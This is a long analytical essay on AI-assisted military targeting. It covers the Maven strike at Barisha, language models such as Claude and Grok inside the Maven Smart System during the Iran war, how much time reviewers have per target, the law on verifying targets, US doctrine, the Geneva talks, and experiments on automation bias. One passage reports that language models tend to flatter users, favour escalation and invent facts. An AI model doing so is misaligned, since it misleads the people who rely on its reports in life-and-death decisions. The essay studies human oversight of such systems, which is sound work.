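A correct detection can still lead to the deaths of people who may have posed no threat. One night in October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi at Barisha in north-western Syria. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving Barakat, a 35-year-old father of five, home after the three had spent the day working at an olive press. Barakat later told NPR that they had pumpkin seeds with them and had bought coffee on the way.

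Most of the US surveillance was directed at the compound. Maven's software detected the friends' vehicle, which the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters, not a drone, fired on the vehicle. Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo died, and Barakat lost his right arm and some use of his left hand. Shabibi's account draws on an interview with Barakat and on Manson's book, which first revealed Maven's role in the attack. Manson is a journalist with good access, but the US military has not publicly confirmed that role.

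The software correctly detected a vehicle moving south through the village, close to a raid in progress, but the detection did not show who was in the vehicle, whether they were armed or whether they knew about the raid. This would count as a success in a test of the detector, so even 100 per cent accuracy in detecting vehicles would not have saved the men.

The commander had reason to worry. At 30 kilometres an hour a vehicle covers 300 metres in 36 seconds, and fighters coming to al-Baghdadi's aid might have arrived that way. But anyone driving home could have approached in the same way, and local people who had not heard about the raid had no reason to stay off the road because of it. A better detector could only have found the vehicle sooner or tracked it more reliably. A reviewer would have needed other evidence to tell labourers from reinforcements, such as earlier footage of where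 the vehicle set out, a view of the men inside, or a change in how it was driven after a warning.

It is not clear from the public record whether anyone looked for such evidence. The military rejected Barakat's claim that the attack had harmed civilians. It opened a second review after an NPR investigation but has not released the results. The people watching had overlooked the vehicle, so without Maven they might never have attacked it. But if the vehicle had carried fighters, the same detection might have saved American lives.

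### One screen for the target and the weapon

"Maven" now refers to several things, including the Maven Smart System, a platform built largely by Palantir that collects detections from Maven's image software and puts them on a shared map with other intelligence. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, including drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. People in the industry told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly.

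Before this, staff moved information between separate systems and sometimes consulted printouts from terminals in different places. Cukor said analysts had spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and about 3 per cent analysing it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that the work had required "about eight or nine systems, where humans were literally moving detections left and right".

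In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, an operator selects an object that the software has detected, which adds it to a targeting workflow. The system finds aircraft or other weapons that could strike the target and ranks them, for instance by distance, fuel and time to strike. The operator chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Potential targets appear in yellow boxes. Blue boxes mark friendly forces and places the military has listed as off limits, such as schools and hospitals.

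This screen shows the operator how the system has labelled the object, where it is and which weapon could reach it first. A yellow box does not show who is in a vehicle or why they are travelling. If a building has no blue box, it may have no protected use, or nobody may have updated the list. Distance, fuel and time to strike help her choose a weapon but do not help her check whether the label is right.

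Putting all the sources on one map should help a reviewer who knows how to use it to compare them. She can check whether a radar track matches the video, but she also needs to know whether two marks on the map have separate origins. The Maven Smart System can take in detections from other companies' software and analyse them with its language-model tools. If a detection comes from one drone's video and a program mentions it in a written assessment, the map and the assessment will agree even if the original label was wrong.

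During Manson's reporting in 2023 and 2024, the developers described a decision cycle with humans at six points. With the Maven Smart System, computers were replacing humans at three of them, and the human at another had become a supervisor. The commander still made the final decision to strike. How well that decision protects people depends on what happened at the other points, because the commander normally chooses among targets that have already passed through them.

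### What language models add

Palantir later connected language models to the system, which work on text and on the output of the pixel-based detector. Sean Batir, a former Maven chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that these models could process thousands of detections, identify patterns over time, help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and suggest responses. CSIS describes tools for querying uploaded documents and building assistants, and a Palantir demonstration in which one of these assistants received detections from drone sensors and recommended next steps.

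This changes what the reviewer has to check. If an assistant reports that trucks have visited a warehouse on six nights and that the pattern suggests weapons deliveries, she can open the six images and confirm the trucks. To test the conclusion, she would have to know how many other warehouses receive trucks at night and whether the assistant left out daytime visits. The report may well be a fair summary of the six images, but it could also be wrong even though every detection in it is right. Young's experiments on stated reasoning suggest that the model's explanation may also leave out what influenced its conclusion.

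According to Manson in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), the system could process around 1,000 targets a day before the language models were added and 5,000 afterwards. An unnamed official at the geospatial agency also told her of a fivefold gain in speed, on top of a tenfold gain from image detection. Neither figure comes with a public test of accuracy.

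She also describes an army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic and was won over. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets came up on his screen, with little idea why the machine had flagged them. This is a single case, and he may have been right to accept most of them. But without checking his decisions against other evidence, nobody could tell from his growing confidence whether the detections had improved or he had stopped scrutinising them.

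### Seventeen seconds and 208 shifts

At 5,000 targets a day, there is one about every 17 seconds. Spending 20 minutes on each would take about 208 eight-hour shifts. The table shows the same calculation for smaller numbers of targets. Its last column uses an estimate from a senior targeting officer. He told Manson in 2024 that he could decide on 80 targets an hour with Maven, or one every 45 seconds, compared with 30 an hour without it.

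| Targets a day | One target every | Shifts needed at 20 minutes each | Shifts needed at 45 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 17 seconds | 208 | 7.8 |
| 1,000 | 86 seconds | 42 | 1.6 |
| 400 | 3.6 minutes | 17 | 0.6 |

Targets come 17 seconds apart, so one person reviewing all of them, day and night, would have 17 seconds for each. With 208 reviewers a day, each target could get 20 minutes. That is about 1 per cent of the 20,000 people who reportedly used the Maven Smart System in May 2025, though few of them would have the right training and clearances. The technology therefore does not make short reviews necessary.

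A command cannot promise 20-minute reviews of 5,000 targets a day and a small staff as well. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the 18th Airborne Corps ran a targeting cell of about 20 people. If all 20 did nothing but review targets for eight hours, they would have less than two minutes for each of the 5,000. At 20 minutes each, they could review 480 a day. The command would have to review fewer targets, shorten the reviews or enlarge the cell.

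Commanders also do not approve a strike on every target the system has processed. Staff may merge duplicates, drop objects that have moved or decide that a target is not worth a missile. According to CSIS figures cited by Al-Monitor, the US campaign in the Iran war settled after three weeks into striking 300 to 500 targets a day. A cell of 20 could have spent about 20 minutes on each. Judging whether a long list of detections endangers people requires knowing where in the process the careful check takes place, and whether whoever does the earlier sorting can discard evidence that a later reviewer would need.

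### Maven and Claude in the Iran war

The combined system had its first large test in 2026. US forces struck over 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours and, by Manson's account, about 6,000 within ten days and more than 12,000 by early April. These totals do not separate drone strikes from those by aircraft and missiles.

Central Command has said that AI helped cut processes that once took hours or days to as little as seconds. It has not named Maven, but Manson separately reports that the Maven Smart System was in use. Fresh Air (2026) introduced her with the statement that Claude, Anthropic's language model, was running inside the system. In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Lyngaas cites several people familiar with US operations who told CNN that tools like Claude had searched the data and flagged potential targets for commanders. Manson describes their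 role slightly differently, saying that the language models do not find targets through computer vision but speed up the steps that lead to a decision.

Both accounts could be correct. A language model might select a building from written reports without examining an image of it. The difference matters to a reviewer, because she can check an image label against the image but should check a language model's flag against every report the model processed. No public evidence shows the steps that led to any Iranian target, so outsiders cannot tell which kind of check the targets needed or received. That includes the school in Minab, where it remains unclear whether AI contributed to the error.

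It is also unclear how much the software contributed to the pace. CSIS writes that 1,000 targets in a day was a tenfold increase over what was possible before the Maven Smart System. But Fresh Air said the strikes that day were nearly double the scale of the "shock and awe" bombing of Iraq in 2003, before the system existed. If so, US forces could already strike several hundred targets a day in 2003, and the tenfold figure must refer to something narrower, perhaps targets that staff find and process during operations. Planners had presumably listed many of the first day's targets in Iran beforehand. Manson says the number of strikes is not necessarily the result of AI.

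The Pentagon switched language models during the year. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, so the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk and ordered its contractors to remove Claude. Stanley later said that a government version of xAI's Grok had supported strikes on 2,000 targets in 96 hours. An analyst who has learned which mistakes one model makes in summaries can't assume that its replacement makes the same ones. According to GZERO Media, the military knows that such models tend to flatter users, favour escalation and invent facts, but does not yet have sufficient fixes.

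### Whether saved time goes into better review

Supporters of the Maven Smart System can argue that it gives analysts more time for analysis, which is a stronger case than speed alone. If Cukor's estimate is right, an analyst used to spend about 14 minutes of an eight-hour shift on analysis and the rest on fetching data. Software that cut the fetching to half the shift would leave four hours for analysis. Retired General Erik Kurilla, who oversaw the 2025 US bombing campaign against Iran, said that operations in Afghanistan had been somewhat limited by the ability to gather and analyse data. Slow work under those conditions was not necessarily careful, and a commander might have had to decide before anyone had found a crucial report.

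How much the person under the yellow box benefits depends on how the command uses the four hours. It can examine the same number of targets more carefully, or process more targets. Kurilla has said that the system he helped build at Central Command could strike more than a thousand targets a day and still had capacity to spare. This suggests that at least some of the time went into processing more targets.

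CSIS writes that the system can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". Its main evidence is an assessment of the 18th Airborne Corps' exercises, in which about 20 people matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff. Kahn and colleagues, who cite the same assessment, describe those 2,000 as support staff. If so, the comparison counts support staff for the 2003 cell but not for the newer one, and some of the 2,000 may have done checks that the 20 left to people outside their cell. Targeting is also easier in exercises than in war. In one of the corps' early live-fire tests, the target was a decoy or decommissioned tank, and no civilians were going to drive past it.

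An essay in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence, accepts that Western forces will want this speed and argues that they must redesign their review to suit it. The essay calculates that a thousand strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds for each decision. That figure overstates the problem, for the reasons given in the table of shifts, but the essay's broader claim that existing procedures were not built for such a pace is plausible. The essay also points out that a lawful strike may still be a mistake, for example if it kills a commander who is in secret ceasefire talks. In British practice, a policy adviser considers whether to strike, separately from the legal adviser, and faster image detection does not shorten that step.

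The essay mainly proposes using AI to help reviewers. A second system would look for precedents, warn of trouble with allies and challenge each recommendation as an opponent would. In an invented example, 500 of 5,000 proposals are wrong, and the second system flags 60 per cent of the wrong ones and 10 per cent of the others. Reviewing the 750 flagged proposals at 20 minutes each would take about 31 eight-hour shifts, compared with 208 for all 5,000. If people caught every error among the 750, they would stop 300 bad proposals. The other 200 would go forward with little human attention, and people might trust them more because the system had not flagged them.

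Those numbers hold only if the critic detects errors the first system missed. If both use the same outdated list of protected buildings, the critic might flag only 20 per cent of the wrong proposals, and 400 would go forward. A critic with different evidence would be far more useful than a more capable one with the same evidence. At Barisha, it might have helped by prompting someone to check what was known about the vehicle apart from its position. That person would still have had to find out in perhaps half a minute, with helicopters overhead.

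The essay concedes that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved. It also warns of a "triage trap", in which software decides which options a commander ever sees. A critic that reviews only the system's proposals would not help with this, because they don't include the discarded options. Staff could instead examine by hand a random sample of what the system rejected or ranked low. This would take up some of the time saved, but not all of it, and would show what kinds of thing the system tends to pass over.

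Palantir's platform might make such checks easier than the older tools did. People told Manson that the system tags every piece of data, so that investigators could trace a decision afterwards and headquarters could watch it as it happened. But she told Hendrix that to judge whether targets are properly vetted, the public would need to know how long the military spends on each decision and how many sources it uses to corroborate each target. The military has published neither figure for Iran.

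## Deciding whether the evidence meets the legal standard

The time a military spends on each target and the sources it consults also matter legally, because an attacker has a duty to verify targets before striking them, whether with a drone, a jet or a helicopter. The laws of war do not set a probability at which a target counts as verified, and states wrote most of these laws long before software began to score people. A legal adviser who calculates that a proposal is 69 per cent likely to be right still has to decide whether that is enough for the strike to go ahead.

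### The rules and the states they bind

Additional Protocol I, a treaty of 1977 that supplements the Geneva Conventions, contains the most detailed version of the rules. Someone reviewing a target proposal needs these articles:

| Articles | What an attacker must do |
|---|---|
| 48, 51(2) and 52(2) | Attack only fighters and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. |
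| 51(3) | Spare civilians, except while they take a direct part in hostilities. |
| 50(1) and 52(3) | In case of doubt, treat a person as a civilian, and presume that a house, school or other normally civilian building is not in military use. |
| 57(2)(a)(i) | Do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful. |
| 57(2)(a)(ii) | Take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. |
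| 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii) | Refrain from an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage anticipated. |
| 57(2)(b) | Cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not lawful or that the harm would be excessive. |

The United States, Israel, Iran, Pakistan and Türkiye have not ratified the protocol, so it does not bind them. It also applies mainly to wars between states, so it does not cover most fighting against armed groups such as al-Qaeda, even by states that have ratified it. The United States or Israel carried out nearly all the strikes described so far, so the protocol did not directly govern those strikes.

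Customary law consists of rules that states follow in practice because they regard them as binding. In 2005 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) concluded in a study that customary law requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, do everything feasible to verify targets and avoid excessive civilian harm, in both international and non-international armed conflicts. The United States disputes parts of the study but accepts that it must distinguish fighters from civilians, take feasible precautions and avoid excessive civilian harm.

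The case for treating the doubt rule as customary law is weaker. In a passage that Just Security quotes, the ICRC noted that many states had objected to a strict interpretation. It concluded that an attacker must carefully assess whether there are "sufficient indications to warrant an attack". It added that states had hardly addressed doubt in conflicts with armed groups. Agencies have most often tracked people by their phones in these conflicts.

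### How much doubt is too much

The Pentagon used to reject the doubt rule. An earlier edition of its Law of War Manual, quoted by Just Security, stated that "no legal presumption of civilian status exists for persons or objects". It said that commanders had to decide in good faith on the information they had, and that a presumption might demand more certainty than war allows. In July 2023 the Pentagon revised the manual and told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. The new rule is much closer to the protocol, but it does not specify how strong the indication must be.

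States that have ratified the protocol also disagree. When Britain ratified it in 1998, it declared that the rule on persons applies only if "substantial doubt" remains after a commander has assessed the information. On a literal reading of the treaty, a 31 per cent chance of killing a civilian is obviously doubt, but a British lawyer would also have to argue that the doubt was substantial for the rule to apply.

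Many military lawyers ask instead what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the same information, and some let the answer depend on what is at stake. Their reasoning resembles a simple inequality. Let p be the probability that the man is a lawful target, B the value of stopping him if he is, and C the weight given to killing him if he is a civilian. On this view, a strike is justified only if:

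p > C ÷ (B + C)

If killing a civilian by mistake counts nine times as heavily as stopping a courier, p must exceed 90 per cent. If the courier is about to deliver a missile that could bring down a helicopter full of soldiers, B might be nine times larger, in which case p need only exceed 50 per cent. The law does not specify these weights, so two lawyers who agree on every fact could choose different ones and disagree about the strike.

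Other lawyers reject this trade-off. They hold that the doubt rule protects a person regardless of how useful his death would be, and that the expected advantage matters only later, when the attacker weighs it against harm to other civilians. Dorsey (2025) warns more generally, in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?*, that relying too heavily on computational models may displace the contextual judgement needed to weigh civilian harm. The inequality can expose an assumption in a lawyer's reasoning, but putting numbers into it would not settle whether that assumption is lawful.

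The score may also measure something other than the legal test for targeting. SKYNET looked for people who behaved like couriers, and Lavender for likely members of armed groups. Just Security points out that belonging to a suspect network does not by itself make someone a lawful target. A civilian loses protection by participating directly in hostilities. Under ICRC guidance from 2009, a driver who takes ammunition to an active front line is doing so, but one who moves it between a factory and a port is not. The guidance also allows attacks on people whose continuous function in an armed group is to fight. The United States takes a broader view of who belongs to such a group.

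Even if the adviser were certain that a man was a courier, she would need to know what he carried and to whom. Phone records are better at showing whom he met than what he carried. Just Security raises the concern that analysts who depend on these records will gradually come to ask whom someone knows instead of what he did.

### Relying on a source that cannot explain itself

Commanders have always relied on sources they could not fully examine, such as informants they never meet and sensors whose engineering they do not understand. This is the best argument for letting them rely on an opaque system, and it is why Just Security finds no inherent legal difference between SKYNET and an informant. The law judges a commander on the information reasonably available at the time, so a decision can be reasonable even if it kills the wrong person.

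Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, applied the same test to the strike on the school in Minab. He told Lyngaas that investigators would ask whether it was "reasonable or unreasonable to rely on the intelligence" and on the output of any AI system involved.

The comparison with informants is weaker for verification. An informant's handler can ask him what he saw, when, and how he knew what was in the crates. His answers may reveal that he was repeating a rumour. If the adviser asks a scoring system the same questions, she may get only the same score, or a list of features that fits a lorry driver equally well. Rereading the proposal does not fulfil the duty in Article 57 to verify the target.

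Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, criticise the assumption that such systems merely help people decide. Using the reported Israeli systems as their case study, they argue that the software is increasingly involved in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, which may leave people with little or no meaningful part in decisions that matter legally. If this is right, an army that takes precautions only at the final approval does not fulfil its duty, because by then the software has already determined much of what the commander knows about the target.

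A commander may still be able to lawfully use a system that cannot give reasons. A reviewer can check a detector's label against clear video, or treat a phone score as a lead and look for other evidence. She is in a much worse position if the score is the main evidence against someone and nothing outside the phone records confirms it. To notice this, she has to know that the claim came from a model. The summaries for senior Israeli officers that Dwoskin described left out that information.

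### Whether good test results can replace reasons

A commander might answer that reasons deserve less weight than test results. Analysts can give convincing reasons for false conclusions, and Young's experiments found that language models often leave out what influenced them. On this view, a system that has been right in 95 per cent of realistic tests offers better protection than an articulate officer whose success rate nobody has measured. Engineers already rely on test results for many safety-critical instruments, and a reviewer who ignored good results would be discarding evidence.

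A test measures a system's performance across many people, but the adviser has to decide about one. In a hypothetical test, engineers check 1,000 people whom a system marked and find that 950 are lawful targets. Forty of the 1,000 are lorry drivers, and only 20 of those are lawful targets. The error rate is 5 per cent overall but 50 per cent for lorry drivers. If the man the adviser is assessing drives a lorry, the overall rate is misleading, as it was for the reporter whom SKYNET marked. The adviser would discover this only if the engineers had reported results for lorry drivers separately and somebody had found out that the man drives a lorry.

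Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) argues that engineers can only partly assess AI systems through simulations and formal methods, and that opacity makes the assessment even less reliable. It concludes that a force cannot comply with the laws of war if it fields a system without understanding its behaviour well enough. That seems too broad for software that only recommends targets, since a force could use a poorly understood system to suggest leads and verify each one by other means. But the conclusion is persuasive where the system's test results are the only reason to believe a proposal.

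### Ten minutes to decide on a farmhouse

In the invented farmhouse case, the phone has a score of 0.91, and about one marked phone in ten belongs to a courier. An armed drone is overhead, and the commander wants an answer in ten minutes. The adviser also has an informant's report that the man in the farmhouse carries weapons for an armed group. If the informant is as reliable as the one in the SKYNET example, and the report is independent of the score, the probability that the man is a courier rises from about 10 to about 69 per cent.

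She can use the ten minutes to question that figure. The table shows how much the answers could matter, again by multiplying the odds by a likelihood ratio. All the ratios are invented.

| What she learns | Likelihood ratio | Probability that he is a courier |
|---|---|---|
| Only the score | – | 10% |
| The informant is independent | 20 | 69% |
| The informant also helped compile the allied agency's list of couriers | 2 | 18% |
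| The informant is independent, and the man drives a lorry for a living | 20 × 0.2 | 31% |
| The informant is independent, and the drone crew have seen men loading long crates at night | 20 × 5 | 92% |

A call to the informant's handler might take two minutes and could lower the figure from 69 per cent to 18. The drone crew can tell her what they have seen at the house and who is inside. These checks are feasible, so approving the strike without them would breach the duty to verify on almost any reading of the law, including the American one.

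If the handler confirmed that the informant is independent but nobody could find out what the man does for a living, lawyers would disagree about whether to approve the strike. A lawyer who focuses on good faith might accept a 69 per cent chance that he is a courier, because two sources agree and he may be moving weapons that night. A stricter lawyer would refuse, because in about 31 of every 100 such strikes the target would not be a courier. She would add that the informant did not say where the weapons were going, so even a real courier might be a civilian whom the force is not allowed to attack at that moment.

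They would probably also disagree about the deadline. If the drone is low on fuel, another may be able to replace it. If the man is about to leave with a missile, people could die during a delay, and the hour-long check is less feasible. But the commander may have set the ten-minute deadline only to keep up the pace of strikes. Human Rights Watch argues that a force that deliberately shortens the time for verification cannot use the lack of time as an excuse for skipping precautions. A commander might reply that he needs a fast pace to stop enemy attacks, a military reason the law lets him consider. He would then have to show that speed was necessary for this target.

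The earlier US manual also allowed commanders to consider the "time, resources, or money" a precaution would take, and how likely it was to benefit civilians, when deciding whether it was feasible. Just Security warns that money spent on finding targets can distort this judgement. If an agency has built a fast system for marking couriers and nothing comparable for recognising civilians, every check made to protect civilians will look slow and unlikely to help.

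The drone crew have also seen a woman and two children in the house, and staff estimate that a strike would kill all three as well as the man. They count three civilian deaths because they assume that he is a lawful target. Allowing for a 31 per cent chance that he is a civilian raises the expected number only slightly, to 3.31. The effect on military advantage matters more, because if he is a civilian, the strike would kill a family and bring no advantage. Some lawyers would reduce the anticipated advantage to reflect this possibility. Others would settle the man's status first and then treat it as a fact, which hides the remaining doubt from whoever weighs the civilian harm against the advantage.

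The adviser could recommend following him and striking on an empty road. This would spare the family, and it might show where he was going. But the drone might lose him, or somebody else might drive away with the phone.

### Software that recommends but does not fire

Pentagon Directive 3000.09, reissued in 2023, governs autonomy in US weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Lyngaas quotes its central requirement, that designers allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected.

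A program that produces a list of names is neither kind of weapon, because a person reads the list and orders the strike. The boundary is less clear for other software. The directive classifies a weapon as semi-autonomous if it points out possible targets to its operator, so a detector built into an armed drone would probably be covered. The same detector on a headquarters computer might not be, even if it identified the same truck. The Maven Smart System falls between these cases because it can recommend both the target and the weapon on one screen but is not part of the weapon.

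Article 36 of Additional Protocol I leaves a similar gap. It requires states to review the legality of any new "weapon, means or method of warfare", but lawyers could disagree about whether choosing targets by algorithm is a new method or the software is just a faster way of reading intelligence.

Even if the directive applied to such software, it would not give a reviewer a right to an explanation. Lyngaas notes that it leaves open what counts as "appropriate" judgement. He also reports that the law makes commanders responsible for targeting decisions but sets no explicit limits on where in the process a force may use AI. The duties to verify targets and weigh harm still apply to every strike, but nobody has spelled out what they require of someone reading a score.

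### The new US doctrine and the presidential memorandum

The 2018 targeting manual described at the start is the newest public edition. The Pentagon revised it in September 2024 and again in April 2026. Bloomberg News reviewed the latest version, which is unclassified but unpublished, and reported on it in June. In a new chapter, the Pentagon describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a person initiates each action, and anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

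The instructions for people who use AI output are general. The military "must exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", and an appendix warns that "automation is not a replacement for human thinking". Commanders remain responsible for following the laws of war, whatever tool they use. The doctrine acknowledges that AI creates serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but does not provide them. None of the passages Bloomberg News quoted sets a minimum number of sources or states what a reviewer should do if the system cannot explain a proposal.

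One passage suggests that AI may compare data from several platforms to "corroborate" what each has collected. This would help reviewers only if the data had separate origins, and could mislead them otherwise. Targeting experts told Bloomberg News that software might check proposals against public sites such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for people to examine. Such a check is independent of secret phone records and takes seconds, so a commander could hardly claim that it was not feasible. Automation could therefore strengthen the duty to verify, even though it could also make that duty harder to meet.

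In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September, to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. An update that covered only weapons would not change the farmhouse adviser's situation.

The Pentagon says publicly that people make every lethal decision. "We follow the law and humans make decisions," Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators in the spring of 2026. "AI is not making lethal decisions." A Pentagon official told Bloomberg News that its AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets". These statements are about the present, so they do not contradict the doctrine, which describes a possible future. They also match the accounts of Maven, in which a commander gives the final order. But a commander who makes the decision himself can still break the law by failing to verify a target when he could have.

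### What the Geneva talks have produced

In Geneva, a group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (the GGE on LAWS) has been drafting elements of a possible international agreement under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, would have states "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias", the tendency to follow a machine's advice against the available evidence. The draft also calls for "understandable human-machine interfaces" and for a human to assess the legal obligations.

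These measures would suit a reviewer of target proposals well, but they apply only to systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention in those tasks. Lavender and the Gospel cannot engage targets. In September 2026 the group's chair explained that a system's capabilities are what matter, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. A drone able to attack by itself could therefore be covered even if its crew approved every strike, but a program that only scores people would not be.

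The automation bias line is also a recommendation, since the draft lists it among things states "should" do "in addition to their legal obligations". In *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the group in March, Stop Killer Robots asked for those words to be removed because it wants the text to become legally binding. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, some participants in the talks complained that the draft had lost earlier language on predictability, traceability and reliability. Of these, traceability would matter most to someone trying to find out where a score came from.

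The wording became more cautious as the deadline approached. The transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that on 3 September the chair presented a new draft in which states would ensure that something "can be understood", because actual understanding is difficult to ensure. At the same meeting Armenia welcomed the draft's safeguards on "reliability and bias", so the draft still contained some language on bias, though this could mean bias in data. The group adopted its report by consensus the next day. Before it did, Türkiye stated for the record that references to human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing law, and that the word "must" reflects only each state's present obligations.

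In November 2026 the convention's member states met to decide what to do with the report. Farge (2026) reports in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* that around 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The United States had proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026). On 21 November the conference gave the experts two more years to draw up an instrument and left open whether it will be binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that delegates replaced the word "negotiate" with "develop" after some delegations objected.

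A political declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023 covers decision-support software. States that endorse it commit to training the people who use or approve such systems to understand their limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding, and each government decides what the training should involve.

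## Rejecting a proposal

The governments that endorsed this declaration assume that people can learn when to overrule a machine. They worry about automation bias, but people can also make the opposite mistake and reject a machine's correct advice, which is called algorithm aversion. The legal adviser in the farmhouse case could make either mistake. If she objects, she also has to persuade a commander who may want the strike to go ahead.

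Psychologists have measured how often people follow bad advice, mostly in simple tasks. None of the experiments described here used a working targeting system, so they are better evidence of how people treat advice than of how often reviewers approve bad strikes.

### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. The civilians were aged 25 or under and had been to university.

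Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own side or an enemy, based on the shape of the wings, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In the five easier rounds, they could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer. In the harder ones, the researchers completely hid one of the three features.

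Participants answered first. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could keep or change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and made the advice right or wrong at random. Their main results come from the easier rounds with AI advice:

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
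| Trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to the wrong answer on wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not change their answer when the advice was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Adjusted probability of following wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The adjusted figures are about twice as high as the raw ones because they cover only the trials with wrong advice, while the raw figures also include trials with correct advice. If the advice was wrong in half the trials, cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of 258 trials (7.8 per cent) and civilians in 143 of 796 (18 per cent). The researchers' statistical model, which also allows for age, sex, practice scores and knowledge of AI, gives nearly the same result. On either measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians.

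Kahn and colleagues class failures to change an answer after correct advice as algorithm aversion, and conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups. That conclusion is doubtful, because the number of trials is about what one would expect if they included every easier round with AI advice, even those in which the advice agreed with the participant. Participants who were already right had no reason to change their answer.

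The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right. If they did as well in the easier rounds, they were already right in about 199 of the 258 trials with correct advice. The advice could have corrected them in the other 59, and they ignored it in about 30 of those. By the same calculation, the civilians, who got 52 per cent of the practice rounds right, ignored the advice in about 304 of 382 such trials. These estimates are rough, because the practice rounds had no time limit, but they suggest that the groups may really differ despite their nearly equal percentages.

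The researchers think military education may explain why the cadets were better at resisting wrong advice, but say they cannot prove it. In their model, knowledge of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. The cadets also differed from the civilians in other ways. They all attended one American academy, volunteered in return for a little course credit, and took part three years later, after language models had become familiar.

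Encouragingly, the cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, whereas the description made little difference to the young civilians. Reviewers should respond to evidence of testing as the cadets did, but they can do so only if someone tells them how well the system has performed.

The experiment did not cover errors of omission, in which people overlook something because the machine did not alert them to it. At Barisha, for example, a reviewer would have needed to notice that nobody had established who was in the vehicle. The experiment also did not include a superior officer, a long shift or any consequence for a wrong answer.

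### A little knowledge of AI

The young civilians came from a larger survey. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave the same aircraft task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. The researchers expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most, because beginners often overestimate how well they understand a subject.

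The results broadly fit this idea. After AI advice, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer. This rose to 25 per cent for people with somewhat more, then fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. If reviewers behave the same way, a short introductory course could make them more inclined to follow a system's advice.

The curve is weaker evidence of automation bias than it appears, because Horowitz and Kahn counted every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. The experts changed their answers less, but some of them may have been rejecting good advice. The sample also included few real experts, as only 25 of about 9,000 people correctly answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI.

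### When the reviewer cannot check the answer

Anyone who doubted the advice in the easier aircraft rounds could work out the answer from the picture. A reviewer given a score based on phone data has no picture of a courier to compare it with, and she may not have formed her own opinion before seeing the score.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested people who could not check a robot's advice. In a simulated drone mission, participants saw eight images of destinations for about two-thirds of a second each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. They answered, heard the robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them that it could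 make mistakes, but it actually agreed or disagreed with them at random.

When the robot disagreed, the 135 people in the first experiment changed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases, and the 423 people in the second experiment, which was online, did so in 67.3 per cent. Accuracy in these cases fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent in the first experiment and from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent in the second, which is worse than guessing. The robot's human appearance explained little of this, since people still changed 65.1 per cent of their answers when a plain machine displayed its verdict in a text box. People who kept their answer after the robot agreed became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right.

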